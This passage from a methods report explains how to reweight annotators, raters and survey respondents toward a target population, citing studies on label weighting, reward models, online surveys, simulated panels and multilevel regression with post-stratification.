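If the developer calculates a weighted share for each comment and then counts all comments equally, the average is 52.5%. This removes only about three-fifths of the bias. If the developer instead applies the weights to individual labels in the loss, comments with more B labels count for more, and the average is the correct 55%.

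The model reaches 55% only if it treats the comments as alike, predicting the same probability for a comment that no B annotator saw as for similar comments that B annotators did see. This works when comments lack B labels by chance and the model can recognise what the comments have in common. It fails if B annotators avoid a whole topic and the two types differ on that topic in an unusual way. In the rival parties example, suppose no B supporter labels the insults to B's own party. A model that generalises from the insults to A's party would learn that B supporters take less offence than A supporters at these comments too, when they actually take more.

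Borrowing also doesn't help when a developer needs a reliable figure for each comment, as in a test set. Assigning annotators from both groups to every test comment would avoid the gap.

Having few labels per image is a reason to train on them one at a time instead of on vote shares. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained a model on 5 to 50 votes per image and tested it against the full set of about 50. They found that three ways of training on single votes all gave a lower loss than training on the shares, at every number of votes. The differences were small, such as 0.56 against 0.59 with five votes, and each result came from only five training runs.

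### Do the weights fade in a heavily trained network?

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect on how many images the networks classified as dogs. The effect also faded in BERT, a language model, though with the most extreme weights this took more than 100 passes. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes.

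The networks could fit every training label, so there was no trade-off between images for the weights to affect. As the loss on each image approaches zero, multiplying it by 256 makes little difference. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove a version of this for linear models in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. If some boundary separates the two labels perfectly, training approaches the same boundary whatever the weights are, and the weights change only how fast it does so.

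Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the weights' fading effect to how quickly cross-entropy shrinks as a model becomes more confident. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, the weights kept their effect and test accuracy was up to 9% higher. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weights help early in training. Their simplified network learned to distinguish the common classes first and the rare ones last when it was trained without weights. Adding weights made it learn both at about the same rate but didn't change the final result.

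Annotation differs from these experiments when one comment has conflicting labels. A model that sees only the text has to give the comment a single probability, so it can't fit both "offensive" and "not offensive". Its loss can't reach zero, and is lowest when that probability equals the weighted share, however long training lasts. Xu and colleagues also prove that the weights determine a unique solution in the part of the data that no boundary can separate. Their proof covers linear models, but the calculation at the start of this section applies to any model flexible enough to fit each comment. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, the weights still had little effect, but each image had only one label, so the network could memorise the wrong ones.

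When annotators label the same comment differently, the weights still affect the model's prediction for that comment, but their effect between comments is lost. A network that fits every comment separately predicts each comment's weighted share, and in the three-annotator example these shares average 52.5% instead of 55%. If each comment has only one label, there is no conflict, and the effect of the weights could fade completely. It could also fade if the model receives each annotator's ID, because the model can then make different predictions for two people who disagree.

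Few developers train long enough to see the full effect. Eckman and colleagues, for instance, made five passes through their data, which had 9 or 12 labels per tweet. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, also preserved some of the weights' influence, with the amount depending on the strength of the penalty. A developer can check whether the weights' influence has faded by training with and without them and comparing the predicted probabilities on new comments.

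### Preference data and reward models

Developers use annotators' choices between pairs of chatbot responses to fit a reward model, which gives every response a score. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a person prefers the first response. For a single pair, estimating this difference is the same problem as labelling a comment. If 55% of the population but only 48.3% of the annotators prefer the first response, weighting the annotators to match the population changes the difference from −0.07 to +0.20.

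Further training can greatly magnify such an error. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised formula, training on the reward multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(β × difference in reward), where β sets how strongly the chatbot favours higher-reward responses. If the two responses were equally likely before training and β is 10, the chatbot would pick the first over the second 34% of the time without annotator weights and 88% with them.

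When there are more than two responses, a single score for each can't always reproduce the share of people who prefer one response to the other in every pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the standard model assumes all annotators share the same underlying preferences. Halpern and colleagues show that when preferences differ, an ideal reward model ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative, a rule known as the Borda count.

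Suppose 55% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z, and 45% rank them Y, Z, X. Y wins 45% of comparisons with X and all comparisons with Z, an average of 72.5%, while X wins 55% against each. If the developer trains on individual choices, Y therefore gets the highest reward, although most people rank X first. If the developer trains on the majority vote for each pair, X wins because it beats both Y and Z. In the unweighted pool, where only 48.3% put X first, Y wins by either method. Weighting therefore changes the winner if the developer uses majority votes, but only the scores if the developer uses individual choices.

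Even a representative pool doesn't guarantee a good outcome for minorities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most customers who give feedback have high incomes and don't want to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Weighting by income would help if low-income students were underrepresented in the feedback. But if they are also a minority of the target population, the chatbot could still learn to leave the grants out, because a choice between two responses doesn't record how much the information matters to the person choosing.

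As with other labels, some raters supply far more comparisons than others. Suppose each of six A raters makes 10 comparisons and each of three B raters makes 40. Applying the weights of 0.75 and 1.5 to every comparison would give the B raters 80% of the total weight instead of half. The developer can fix this by dividing each rater's weight by the number of comparisons they made, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) does. Equalising raters doesn't always change much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) averaged one measure twice, first counting every pair equally, then every annotator equally, and the results differed by less than a point in each category.

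When raters give scores instead of choosing between responses, they may also use the scale differently, which weighting doesn't correct. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) adjusted a reward model's predictions to each rater's habits, relying more on the overall average for people with few ratings. This reduced error by 8.6% when predicting scores out of 100. The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting one person's scale doesn't change which response they prefer. Raj also tested whether six characteristics, including age, education and politics, could replace the individual adjustments. Only gender was clearly associated with the adjustments, and it explained just 1.8% of the variation in how high or low people tended to score.

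## Has reweighting reduced bias where it has been tried?

Reweighting has removed a large part of the bias when researchers weighted on a trait closely tied to the answers, but usually little when they weighted on standard demographics alone. The best evidence comes from surveys, because researchers can check the results against official statistics. Trials with annotators give weaker evidence, because one used simulated labels and two others had people judge chatbots when nobody knew how the whole population would have judged them.

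### Demographic and political weights in online surveys

*For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) tested weighting on more than 30,000 interviews with American adults who had volunteered for online surveys. The questionnaire included 24 questions also used in high-quality government surveys, such as whether people had voted or received food stamps. The difference between the volunteers' answers and the government figures is an estimate of the bias, though the government figures also contain some error.

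The researchers weighted the volunteers first on demographics alone (age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region). They then added four political characteristics: party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian. The table gives the average bias in percentage points.

| Weighting characteristics | All 24 questions | Questions on political engagement |
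|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 22.3 |
| Demographics | 7.7 | 19.4 |
| Demographics and politics | 6.3 | 10.6 |

The figures for all 24 questions come from raking. Those for political engagement come from a more elaborate method, which did 0.5 to 1.2 points better than raking on these questions.

Demographic weights removed only 8% of the average bias, and adding the political characteristics raised this to 25%. Bias fell most on the questions most strongly associated with the political characteristics. Neither set of weights made much difference on questions about family and personal circumstances. The choice of statistical method mattered less than the choice of characteristics. The best alternative to raking reduced the average bias by another 0.3 points at most, compared with 1.4 points from adding the political characteristics.

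Demographic weights may have had little to correct because the survey companies had already used quotas to control the demographic mix of their samples. An annotator pool recruited without quotas could be more lopsided, giving demographic weights more to correct.

The voting estimates show most clearly why weighting on political characteristics helped. The share of registered voters in the samples was 19 percentage points too high, and people who aren't registered generally can't vote. Before weighting, the share who said they had voted was 23 points too high for 2012 and 32 points too high for 2014. Demographic weights reduced these errors by only 4 and 3 points. Adding the political characteristics reduced them to 8 and 17 points.

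Mercer and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining error may come from people who falsely claimed to have voted. Another possible reason is that registered voters who join online panels are more interested in politics than other registered voters. That would be within-stratum bias, which weighting on registration can't remove.

Labels have more in common with opinions than with facts such as whether someone voted. Some opinions also shifted when the researchers added the political characteristics to the demographic weights:

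| Opinion | Demographic weights | Demographic and political weights |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law | 51% | 46% |
| Approves of President Obama | 56% | 52% |
| Sees a lot of discrimination against Black people | 58% | 55% |
| Sees a lot of discrimination against gay and lesbian people | 60% | 57% |
| Thinks immigrants strengthen the country | 51% | 50% |
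| Thinks the economic system unfairly favours the powerful | 72% | 72% |

Demographic weights alone had barely changed the first two figures. The samples contained too many Democrats, and weighting on age, sex, race, education and region barely corrected this. No official statistics exist for these opinions, so the bias is unknown. But the political weights brought the results on the health law and the president closer to those of polls that had recruited people at random.

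The same could happen with annotators. If supporters of one party are more willing to label political comments, weighting on age and sex may leave the labels almost as partisan as before. The University of Michigan Survey Research Center's *Research Highlight* (2025) points out that standard weights may not be enough when willingness to respond depends on the opinion a poll measures.

### Where weighting increased the error

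In the same surveys, weighting made the answers about personal finances less accurate. The volunteers were poorer than the public. The share of households with incomes of at least $100,000 was 8 percentage points too low, and the share that had received food stamps was 13 points too high. But the volunteers were also better educated, with 6 points too many postgraduates and 8 points too few people who hadn't finished high school.

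Demographic weights corrected the education imbalance by giving more influence to people with less schooling. Those people also tend to have less money, so the weighted samples looked even poorer. Weighting on political characteristics increased the error further, because the samples had too many registered voters, who tend to be better off.

Education and voter registration were both correlated with the answers, so the weights moved the averages, but in the wrong direction, because they corrected only one of two opposite imbalances. Mercer and colleagues suggest also weighting on a more direct measure of people's economic situation. A pool of well-educated but poorly paid crowdworkers could cause a similar problem if income affects their labels.

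Weighting can also leave large errors in the results for a particular group. Among Hispanic adults, the average error was still 10.5 points after raking on demographics and politics, the largest of any group the researchers examined. Using more interviews and a more elaborate method reduced it only to about 9 points. The Hispanic volunteers evidently differed from other Hispanic adults in ways that the weights didn't capture.

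Such failures may not be rare. Mercer noted in a talk that the error was larger after weighting in 12 of 17 online samples (slides from the National Institute of Statistical Sciences, 2017).

### Small effects in simulated surveys

Weighting made almost no difference when language models played survey respondents. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) gave models descriptions of people, each listing four demographic traits. The models then answered six questions from four real surveys as up to 500 of these people. Each question allowed several answers. In one version the model chose the options that applied, and in the other it gave a probability for every option.

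Doudkin used raking to reweight these simulated people to match the population, then compared their answers with real respondents' answers. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| How the models answered | Unweighted | Raked |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing options | 17.56 | 17.71 |
| Giving probabilities | 10.64 | 10.60 |

Raking had little imbalance to correct, since no demographic group's share was off by more than 5.4 points. If a group were 5.4 points too large and chose an option 20 points more often than everyone else, correcting the group's size would change the option's overall share by only 1.1 points, a small part of a 17-point error.

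Many of the chosen answers also didn't vary at all. Doudkin found that in 100 of 206 combinations of a model and an answer option, either every simulated person chose the option or nobody did. For example, two of the five models tested on one question produced no simulated Americans who had visited an emergency room, while 22% of real respondents had. Reweighting the simulated people can't raise that share above zero. In a separate test of two models on 13 life events, only 4 or 5 of the options varied between demographic groups when the models had to choose.

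Doudkin's result therefore shows that weights can't fix unrealistic answers, but it is little evidence about weighting real annotators. It is more relevant to developers who use language models as annotators and give them different demographic profiles. If the model returns the same label for every profile, reweighting the profiles doesn't change the combined label.

*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* reports that weighting also barely reduced systematic bias in a Korean computer simulation of presidential election polls (Jang, Hong and Cho, 2014). The simulation weighted respondents by sex, age and region, as Korean election polls must. The size of the reduction depended on how well the weighting characteristics explained the variable of interest. This agrees with the results from real volunteers, where weighting by party and voter registration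 reduced bias more on political questions than weighting by demographics did.

*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions* also tested raking on a million synthetic profiles of Korean adults. The share of any group defined by sex, age and province could be off by up to 1.81 percentage points before raking and up to 0.73 points after. The test checked only the profiles' demographics, not how they would answer, so it doesn't contradict the simulation. A developer who checks only whether the weighted annotators match the census is also testing demographics and not answers.

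### Simulated annotators

The PAIR study is the most direct test of reweighting for annotation, but its annotators were simulated. Eckman and colleagues began with 3,000 tweets, each with 15 real labels for offensive language and 15 for hate speech. For each type, they randomly kept 12 labels per tweet and used the share that were positive, such as "offensive", as a starting point.

They then shifted this probability by 5 to 30 percentage points, down for type A annotators and up for type B annotators. For each size of shift, they drew new labels and built four training sets. The last column gives the expected bias for a 30-point shift, for tweets where neither probability reaches 0% or 100%.

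| Training set | A labels per tweet | B labels per tweet | Expected bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Unbalanced, 9 labels | 6 | 3 | −10 points |
| Unbalanced, 12 labels | 9 | 3 | −15 points |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice | 0 |

The unbalanced set with 12 labels has as many labels as the representative set. If models trained on this unbalanced set do worse, a shortage of labels can't be the reason.

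Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, on 2,000 of the tweets. They used 500 more to tune the training and the last 500 to test the result. They trained each model five times with different random seeds. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's probability for a tweet and the tweet's original share of positive labels.

For offensive language, PAIR worked as intended. The calibration error of models trained on the unbalanced sets grew as the two types differed more. With the adjusted set, the error didn't grow and stayed close to that of the representative set. F1 scores fell for every set as the types differed more, but they were similar across all four sets, since a model can have biased probabilities and still choose the same labels.

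For hate speech, PAIR improved neither calibration nor F1. When the shift was between 10 and 20 points, the representative set even gave the worst calibration of the four. Eckman and colleagues think the likely cause is that only 16.7% of the labels were hate speech, which left the models little to learn from.

The calibration measure may be another cause. Suppose none of the original annotators called a tweet hateful, and the shift is 20 points. As in the earlier example, type A annotators stay at 0% while type B annotators rise to 20%. The simulated population's share is then 10%, but the measure still compares the model with the original 0%. A model that learned the population's share would have an error of 10 points. Models that learned from the unbalanced sets would have errors of only 6.7 and 5 points, although they are further from the population. This can't explain why the adjusted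 set also scored better than the representative one, since both have an expected share of 10%. Chance may have contributed to that difference, because the researchers drew only one version of each training set.

They repeated the experiment on difficult tweets, those whose original share of positive labels was between 40% and 60% (267 tweets for offensive language and 360 for hate speech). PAIR now improved calibration on both tasks, and there were signs of better F1 scores for hate speech. Positive labels are common among these tweets, so the result supports the explanation that the rarity of positive labels caused the earlier problem. But the result would also be expected if the measure was at fault, because a shift of up to 30 points never takes these tweets to 0% or 100%.

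PAIR had an advantage that real reweighting doesn't, because Eckman and colleagues built the link between the weighting characteristic and the labels into their simulation: "differences in annotations were driven solely by group membership". The B annotators in the pool also had the same labeling probabilities as other B people, so there was no within-stratum bias. The experiment shows that a model can learn the correction when the weights are right, but it doesn't show that weights based on age or education would be right for real annotators.

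### Real raters and a public constitution

Sana and colleagues tried reweighting on real preference data from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from several countries talked to chatbots, scored the responses and gave details about themselves. The dataset yielded 57,750 pairs of better and worse responses from 1,394 raters. They aimed to make the raters resemble American adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.

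Their method borrows from citizens' assemblies, which often choose members by sortition, a lottery with quotas. The lottery picked panels of 145 raters, the largest size that could meet the quotas. To avoid neglecting people with rare combinations of traits, the researchers used a lottery that maximized the lowest chance any rater had of being selected.

They then used the lottery to train one model only on ratings from a single panel, and another on ratings from all the raters, with each rater's weight equal to their chance of selection. Raters from overrepresented groups are less likely to be selected, so their ratings count for less.

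For comparison, the researchers trained a model on unweighted data from all raters and another on data from a subset that PRISM's creators had chosen to represent the United States. All the models started from versions of Llama with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters.

The researchers judged the models against a constitution for chatbots, 75 rules based on proposals and votes from about 1,000 Americans. They had GPT-5.2 write 40 questions for each rule and rank the models' answers five times per question. A model's score in the table is the average number of the other four models it beat, using the versions with 8 billion parameters.

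| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One selected panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The order was the same for the smaller models. In direct comparisons, the weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.6% to 53.4%. The panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time.

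The advantage of weighting is small, and demographics may not be the reason for it. The weighting also corrected for how many comparisons each rater had made, whereas raters who made more comparisons counted for more in the unweighted model. A model that gave every rater equal weight would have separated this effect from that of demographics. The judge also slightly favoured long answers, which won 53.7% of comparisons. If the weighted model tended to write longer answers, length alone might explain its advantage.

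The researchers assumed without testing that the seven traits were related to what raters prefer. The scores also can't show how much pool bias the weights removed, because they measure how well answers follow a set of rules, as judged by another model, rather than how far the answers are from the preferences of American adults.

### Why the panel beat the weights

The panel's large advantage is surprising because Sana and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same objective on average. Let Lᵢ be a model's average loss on rater i's comparisons, and πᵢ the rater's chance of selection. The loss on one panel is the sum of Lᵢ over its members, divided by 145. Averaged over every panel the lottery could draw, each rater's loss counts in proportion to their chance of selection:

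average panel loss = (1/145) × Σ πᵢLᵢ = weighted loss

This holds for any fixed model, but a model trained on a single panel may not match one trained on the weighted data, just as one random sample may not match the average of all possible samples. The panel the researchers drew may have contained raters whose preferences happened to suit the constitution.

The models also differed in how often their training data was repeated. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the models that used all raters trained on each pair about twice, while the panel model trained on each of its pairs about 20 times. The panel model's parameters moved 17% further from their starting values than the weighted model's. Sana and colleagues therefore trained another panel model for fewer steps, until its parameters had moved about as far as those of the models that used all raters. It still came first,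 with a score of 2.44, but it had trained on each pair about 12 times, so this check doesn't rule out an effect of repetition.

Both models trained on small datasets beat both models trained on the full dataset. This could be because representative raters produce better models, or because the judge prefers models trained repeatedly on a few people's choices. The comparison didn't include a model trained on 145 raters picked without quotas, which could have helped distinguish these explanations.

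The way the software averaged the loss may have slightly limited the weighted model's performance. For each small batch of training data, it divided the weighted loss by the batch's total weight. A comparison with a large weight increases that total, which reduces its own influence, so the most heavily weighted comparisons counted somewhat less than the formula specifies.

Sana and colleagues suggest that the lottery may cover scarce groups better than PRISM's fixed subset. This could explain why the panel beat the subset, but not why it beat the weights, since the panel and the weights came from the same lottery. They also conclude that it is better to collect preferences from a representative group than to correct for an unrepresentative one afterwards. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they chose the panel from raters whose preferences were already in PRISM.

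With only one panel, it is unclear how much the result depends on which raters the lottery selected. The confidence intervals reflect variation between questions and rankings, but not between panels. They support the claim that this panel produced a higher-scoring model, but don't show whether another 145 raters from the same lottery would too.

Only 56 of the panel's 145 members had taken part in the United States, and 27 had taken part in Britain. The quotas made the panel resemble American adults in age, religion and five other traits, but not in nationality. If people in other countries judge chatbots differently from Americans with the same traits, neither the panel nor the weights remove the resulting bias.

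### A chatbot ranking with census weights

HUMAINE, the Prolific project described earlier, weights its results to census data. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) used it to rank 28 chatbots. The 23,404 participants talked to each pair of chatbots for at least three turns, then chose the better one overall and on four qualities, or declared a tie.

The researchers recruited similar numbers of people for 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Their statistical model gives each chatbot an overall rating, plus an estimated adjustment for how each group differs from the average. To represent the population, they weight these adjustments by each group's census share instead of weighting individual votes.

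In this case the researchers measured the link between the characteristics and the judgements. On average, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

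Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the weighted ranking, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. HUMAINE shows that groups disagree, but Petrova and colleagues published no unweighted ranking, so readers can't tell how much weighting changed the result.

The effect of weighting depends on the groups' sizes as well as how much they disagree. Suppose young people prefer a certain chatbot to its rival 59% of the time, middle-aged people 50% and older people 41%. With equal numbers from each group, the average is 50%. If the population is 30% young, 30% middle-aged and 40% older, weighting lowers the average only to 49.1%, because the sample was already nearly in proportion to the population.

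Ethnic groups differ much more in size than age groups. Suppose the largest of four ethnic groups prefers the chatbot 56% of the time and the other three prefer it 48% of the time. Equal numbers of annotators from each group again give an average of 50%. But if the largest group is 60% of the population, weighting raises the average to 52.8%. The groups disagree less than half as much as in the age example, yet weighting has three times the effect. Many chatbots in the lower half of HUMAINE's ranking were almost tied, so a shift of this size could change their order.

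Within-stratum bias could remain too, for instance if older people who sign up for online studies judge chatbots differently from others their age.

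## How should weighting characteristics be chosen?

Developers should first look for traits that predict the labels, then check whether those traits also predict who takes part. Little and Vartivarian recommend this order because, in the four cases described earlier, weighting on a trait that predicts only the labels does no harm, while weighting on one that predicts only participation reduces precision.

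An imbalance between an annotator pool and the population does not by itself show that the pool labels differently. For example, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, cite studies showing that crowdworkers are younger, better educated and poorer than the general population, and spend more time at home and alone. Anyone can find such imbalances by comparing a pool with the census, so it is tempting to weight on the most striking one. Kreuter and Olson observe that survey researchers have spent years finding traits that predict who responds, often without knowing whether those traits are related to the answers, and annotation researchers could do the same.

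### Testing candidate traits in a pilot

Candidate characteristics should come from theory. In the PAIR study, Eckman and colleagues recommend using social science research to identify traits that influence both willingness to annotate and the annotations. For offensive language, the studies described earlier suggest attitudes to racism and free speech, as well as age, education and politics. The list should be short, because each extra trait is another chance to mistake noise for a pattern, and annotators may not want to answer personal questions. To address the privacy concern, *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) trained models to predict individual ratings with some of the questions about annotators left out, and compared which questions contributed to accuracy.

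The developer then runs a pilot with many annotators per item, recruited in the same way as for the main job. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), 60 to 104 people rated each of 1,340 conversations with a chatbot. In one, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. This 34-point gap has a standard error of about 14 points, so a pilot has to combine many items to measure a trait's effect well.

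It also needs many people, and more items can't make up for too few of them. Suppose annotators' personal habits have a variance of 0.03 and the rest of the variation in a single label has a variance of 0.13. If two equal groups have m annotators each, and everyone labels k items, then:

variance of the gap between groups = 2 × [0.03/m + 0.13/(m × k)]

With 200 annotators labelling 50 items each, the standard error of the gap is 2.6 points. With 20 annotators labelling 500 items each, it is 7.8 points, although the total number of labels is the same. Using the larger group may be practical. Participants in the POPQUORN study by Pei and Jurgens took a median of 13 minutes to rate 50 comments, so 200 people would need about 43 hours in total at that pace.

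It helps to have some annotators relabel a few items some weeks later, because with only one label per person and item, a lasting personal reaction to the item looks the same as a moment's inattention. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), which examines how well language models imitate individual survey respondents, separates the two using answers people gave on two occasions. If annotators often contradict themselves, much of their disagreement is noise that no trait could explain, and there is little point in searching for better traits.

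The next step is to fit a model to the pilot labels. For a trait that annotators either have (x = 1) or don't (x = 0), it could be:

log-odds that annotator j calls item i offensive = αᵢ + uⱼ + βxⱼ + γᵢxⱼ

Here αᵢ is how offensive the item is in general, uⱼ is the annotator's tendency to be strict or lenient, β is the average effect of the trait, and γᵢ is how much the effect on this item differs from that average. Leaving out uⱼ makes the results look far more certain than they are, as the reanalysis of POPQUORN showed. Leaving out γᵢ would hide cases like the rival parties, where the trait has opposite effects on different comments and β is near zero.

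*Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) used a similar model to measure how the traits of 400 crowdworkers affected their labels. Homan and colleagues used one that also lets traits interact, and found strong combined effects of ethnicity and gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. They also report that education had a distinctive effect among Indigenous raters, but with only ten such raters, it would be rash to base weights on that result.

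From the model, the developer predicts the average label in each stratum and calculates how far weighting would move the overall average:

shift = Σ (population share − pool share) × average label in the stratum

The developer can estimate the uncertainty by repeating the whole calculation on many random resamples of the annotators. Each resample should draw annotators with all their labels, because drawing individual labels would again overstate the certainty. The developer should also run the calculation separately for each main type of item, because shifts in opposite directions could cancel out in the combined result.

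The last step compares the estimated error with and without weights. Little and Vartivarian's formulas amount to the following, where d is the shift, V₀ and V₁ are the variances of the unweighted and weighted averages, and V(d) is the variance of the shift:

mean squared error without weights ≈ V₀ + max(0, d² − V(d))

mean squared error with weights ≈ V₁

The shift is the estimate of bias. Subtracting V(d) accounts for the shift that chance alone would produce. The formulas somewhat overstate the benefit of weighting because they assume it removes all the bias.

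### A choice between three traits

Suppose 400 annotators each label one comment, and half of them call it offensive. The developer is considering three traits, each of which half the population has. The traits are unrelated to one another.

- Strict people call the comment offensive 40 points more often than lenient people, but are no more likely to take part.
- People who work from home make up 80% of the annotators, but judge the comment like everyone else.
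- People over 50 call it offensive 20 points more often than younger people, and make up only a third of the annotators.

The population average is 53.3%, so the unweighted average is 3.3 points too low. The whole bias comes from age.

| Weighting trait | Shift | Remaining bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −3.3 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Strictness | 0 | −3.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
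| Working from home | 0 | −3.3 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Age | +3.3 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Strictness and age | +3.3 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Age is the best single trait to weight on, although strictness predicts the labels better and working from home predicts participation better. With 4,000 annotators, weighting on age alone would reduce the error to 0.8 points, compared with about 3.4 or 3.5 for either of the other traits alone. Weighting on both age and strictness helps a little more.

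In practice, a developer has only estimates of these shifts. For age, the estimated shift of 3.3 points has a standard error of 0.9, so it is unlikely to be chance. For working from home, the true shift is zero, but the standard error is 1.9 points. A developer using the formulas would wrongly choose to weight whenever the estimated shift exceeded 2.7 points in either direction, which would happen about one time in six. A developer who tests ten useless traits should therefore expect one or two to appear useful. This is another reason to begin with theory and to confirm a surprising result with new annotators before using it.

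Nguyen and Zhang also suggest calculating several differently weighted averages and comparing the results and their variances. If only weak predictors of the outcome are available, they prioritize limiting the loss of precision and avoiding spurious corrections.

### Traits without population figures

The example assumed that the developer knows how many people in the population are strict. A census provides population figures for age, but not for attitudes to swearing. The benchmark problem is that the traits that predict labels best are often attitudes, for which reliable population figures are scarce.

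Pollsters face the same difficulty. Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, give the example of interest in politics, which predicts both who answers a poll and how they answer. Pollsters seldom weight on it because they lack population figures for it. Large surveys do provide figures for party identification, but the paper describes an open debate over whether to weight on it.

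A wrong benchmark creates its own bias, equal to the error in the population share times the gap in labels. If the developer assumed that 50% of people are strict when the true figure is 40%, the weighted average would be 4 points too high, which is more than the bias that weighting on age removed.

Some high-quality national surveys ask about attitudes, and a developer can copy a question from one of them. The developer should keep the wording and answer options identical, since a small change can alter how many people agree. The survey must also cover the target population.

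A developer can't weight by strictness calculated from the labels themselves, such as the share of comments each annotator called offensive, even though it would predict the labels extremely well. Nobody outside the pool has labelled the comments, so the population's share of strict people is unknown. If the developer assumes a share, that assumption largely determines the weighted average. The developer could instead put a few standard comments, separate from the dataset, in a survey of a representative sample and give the same comments to the annotators. The survey would provide a population benchmark for strictness on those comments, but the developer would have to pay for it.

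### Combining several traits

With two or more traits, the direction of each effect matters as well as its strength. Kreuter and Olson show that when two traits are unrelated, each adds its own term to the correlation between participation and the outcome, equal to the trait's effect on participation multiplied by its effect on the outcome. In a survey about wealth, for example, the terms for age and education can have opposite signs, because older people tend to be wealthier but less willing to take part, while educated people tend to be wealthier and more willing.

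The developer should therefore calculate the shift for each trait alone and for all of them together, to avoid correcting only one of two opposite imbalances. In Kreuter and Olson's simulations, when both traits had equally strong but opposite effects, even weighting on both increased the total error, because the biases already cancelled and weighting only added variance. This is a reason to leave an overall average unweighted, but it doesn't apply to individual comments or topics if the two biases cancel only across the whole dataset.

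Weighting on more traits is not always better, even when their effects point the same way. In the simulations where one trait strongly predicted the outcome and another barely did, weighting on the strong predictor alone gave the smallest total error.

The developer must also decide whether to cross the traits, which means weighting on their combinations, because raking on each trait separately can miss an imbalance in those combinations. Suppose the population is divided equally among younger women, older women, younger men and older men. Older women call a comment offensive 70% of the time and everyone else 40% of the time, so the population average is 47.5%. If younger women and older men each make up 35% of the pool, and the other two groups 15% each, the pool is still half female and half older. Raking on sex and age therefore leaves the pool's average at 44.5%, while crossing the traits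 raises it to 47.5%.

This happened in polling for the 2016 American election. Research cited by Hartman and Huang found that pollsters needed to account for combinations of education, ethnicity and region, not just each trait separately. A practical compromise is to rake on the separate traits plus the one or two combinations that matter most. In their own example, Hartman and Huang rake on six traits and the combination of party and education. For annotators, the pilot can show which combinations to include.

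The best weights for one kind of label may be useless for another. Surveys usually apply a single set of weights to every question, but Little and Vartivarian suggest weighting only the outcomes for which it reduces the estimated error. Varying the weights by outcome is awkward for a statistical agency, because its users want one set. A developer can more easily weight annotators by politics for labels about political insults and leave labels about spelling unweighted. Developers should use the pilot to choose the weights before they see the main results, so that they don't pick the weights that give the answer they prefer.

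### Multilevel models for small strata

A statistical model can help when crossing traits leaves some strata with few or no annotators. Little and Vartivarian mention models that shrink the weights towards equality, with more shrinkage for outcomes only weakly related to the traits. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) instead fits a model that predicts the average label in every stratum, then averages those predictions, weighting each by its stratum's population share.

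The model's estimate for a stratum is a compromise between the labels from that stratum and a prediction based on everyone else. In a simple version, the weight on the stratum's own labels is:

n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of annotators in the stratum, σ² is the variance of a single label, and τ² is the variance of the strata's true averages around their predictions. If σ² is 0.25 and strata typically differ from their predictions by 10 points, σ²/τ² is 25. Suppose three annotators in a stratum all say "offensive", while the model predicts 50% from people with similar traits. The stratum's own labels get a weight of 3/28, or 11%, so the estimate is 55% instead of 100%. With 300 annotators, their labels would get a weight of 92%.

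*Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared MRP with raking on a survey of 4,364 women recruited through Twitter, who said whether they had kept their surname when they married. In the sample, 46% had. The estimate for all American women married to men was 26% with raking and 29% with MRP. Many of the raking weights were above 30, so a few women had a lot of influence. The standard error was about 2.1 percentage points with raking and 1.6 with MRP.

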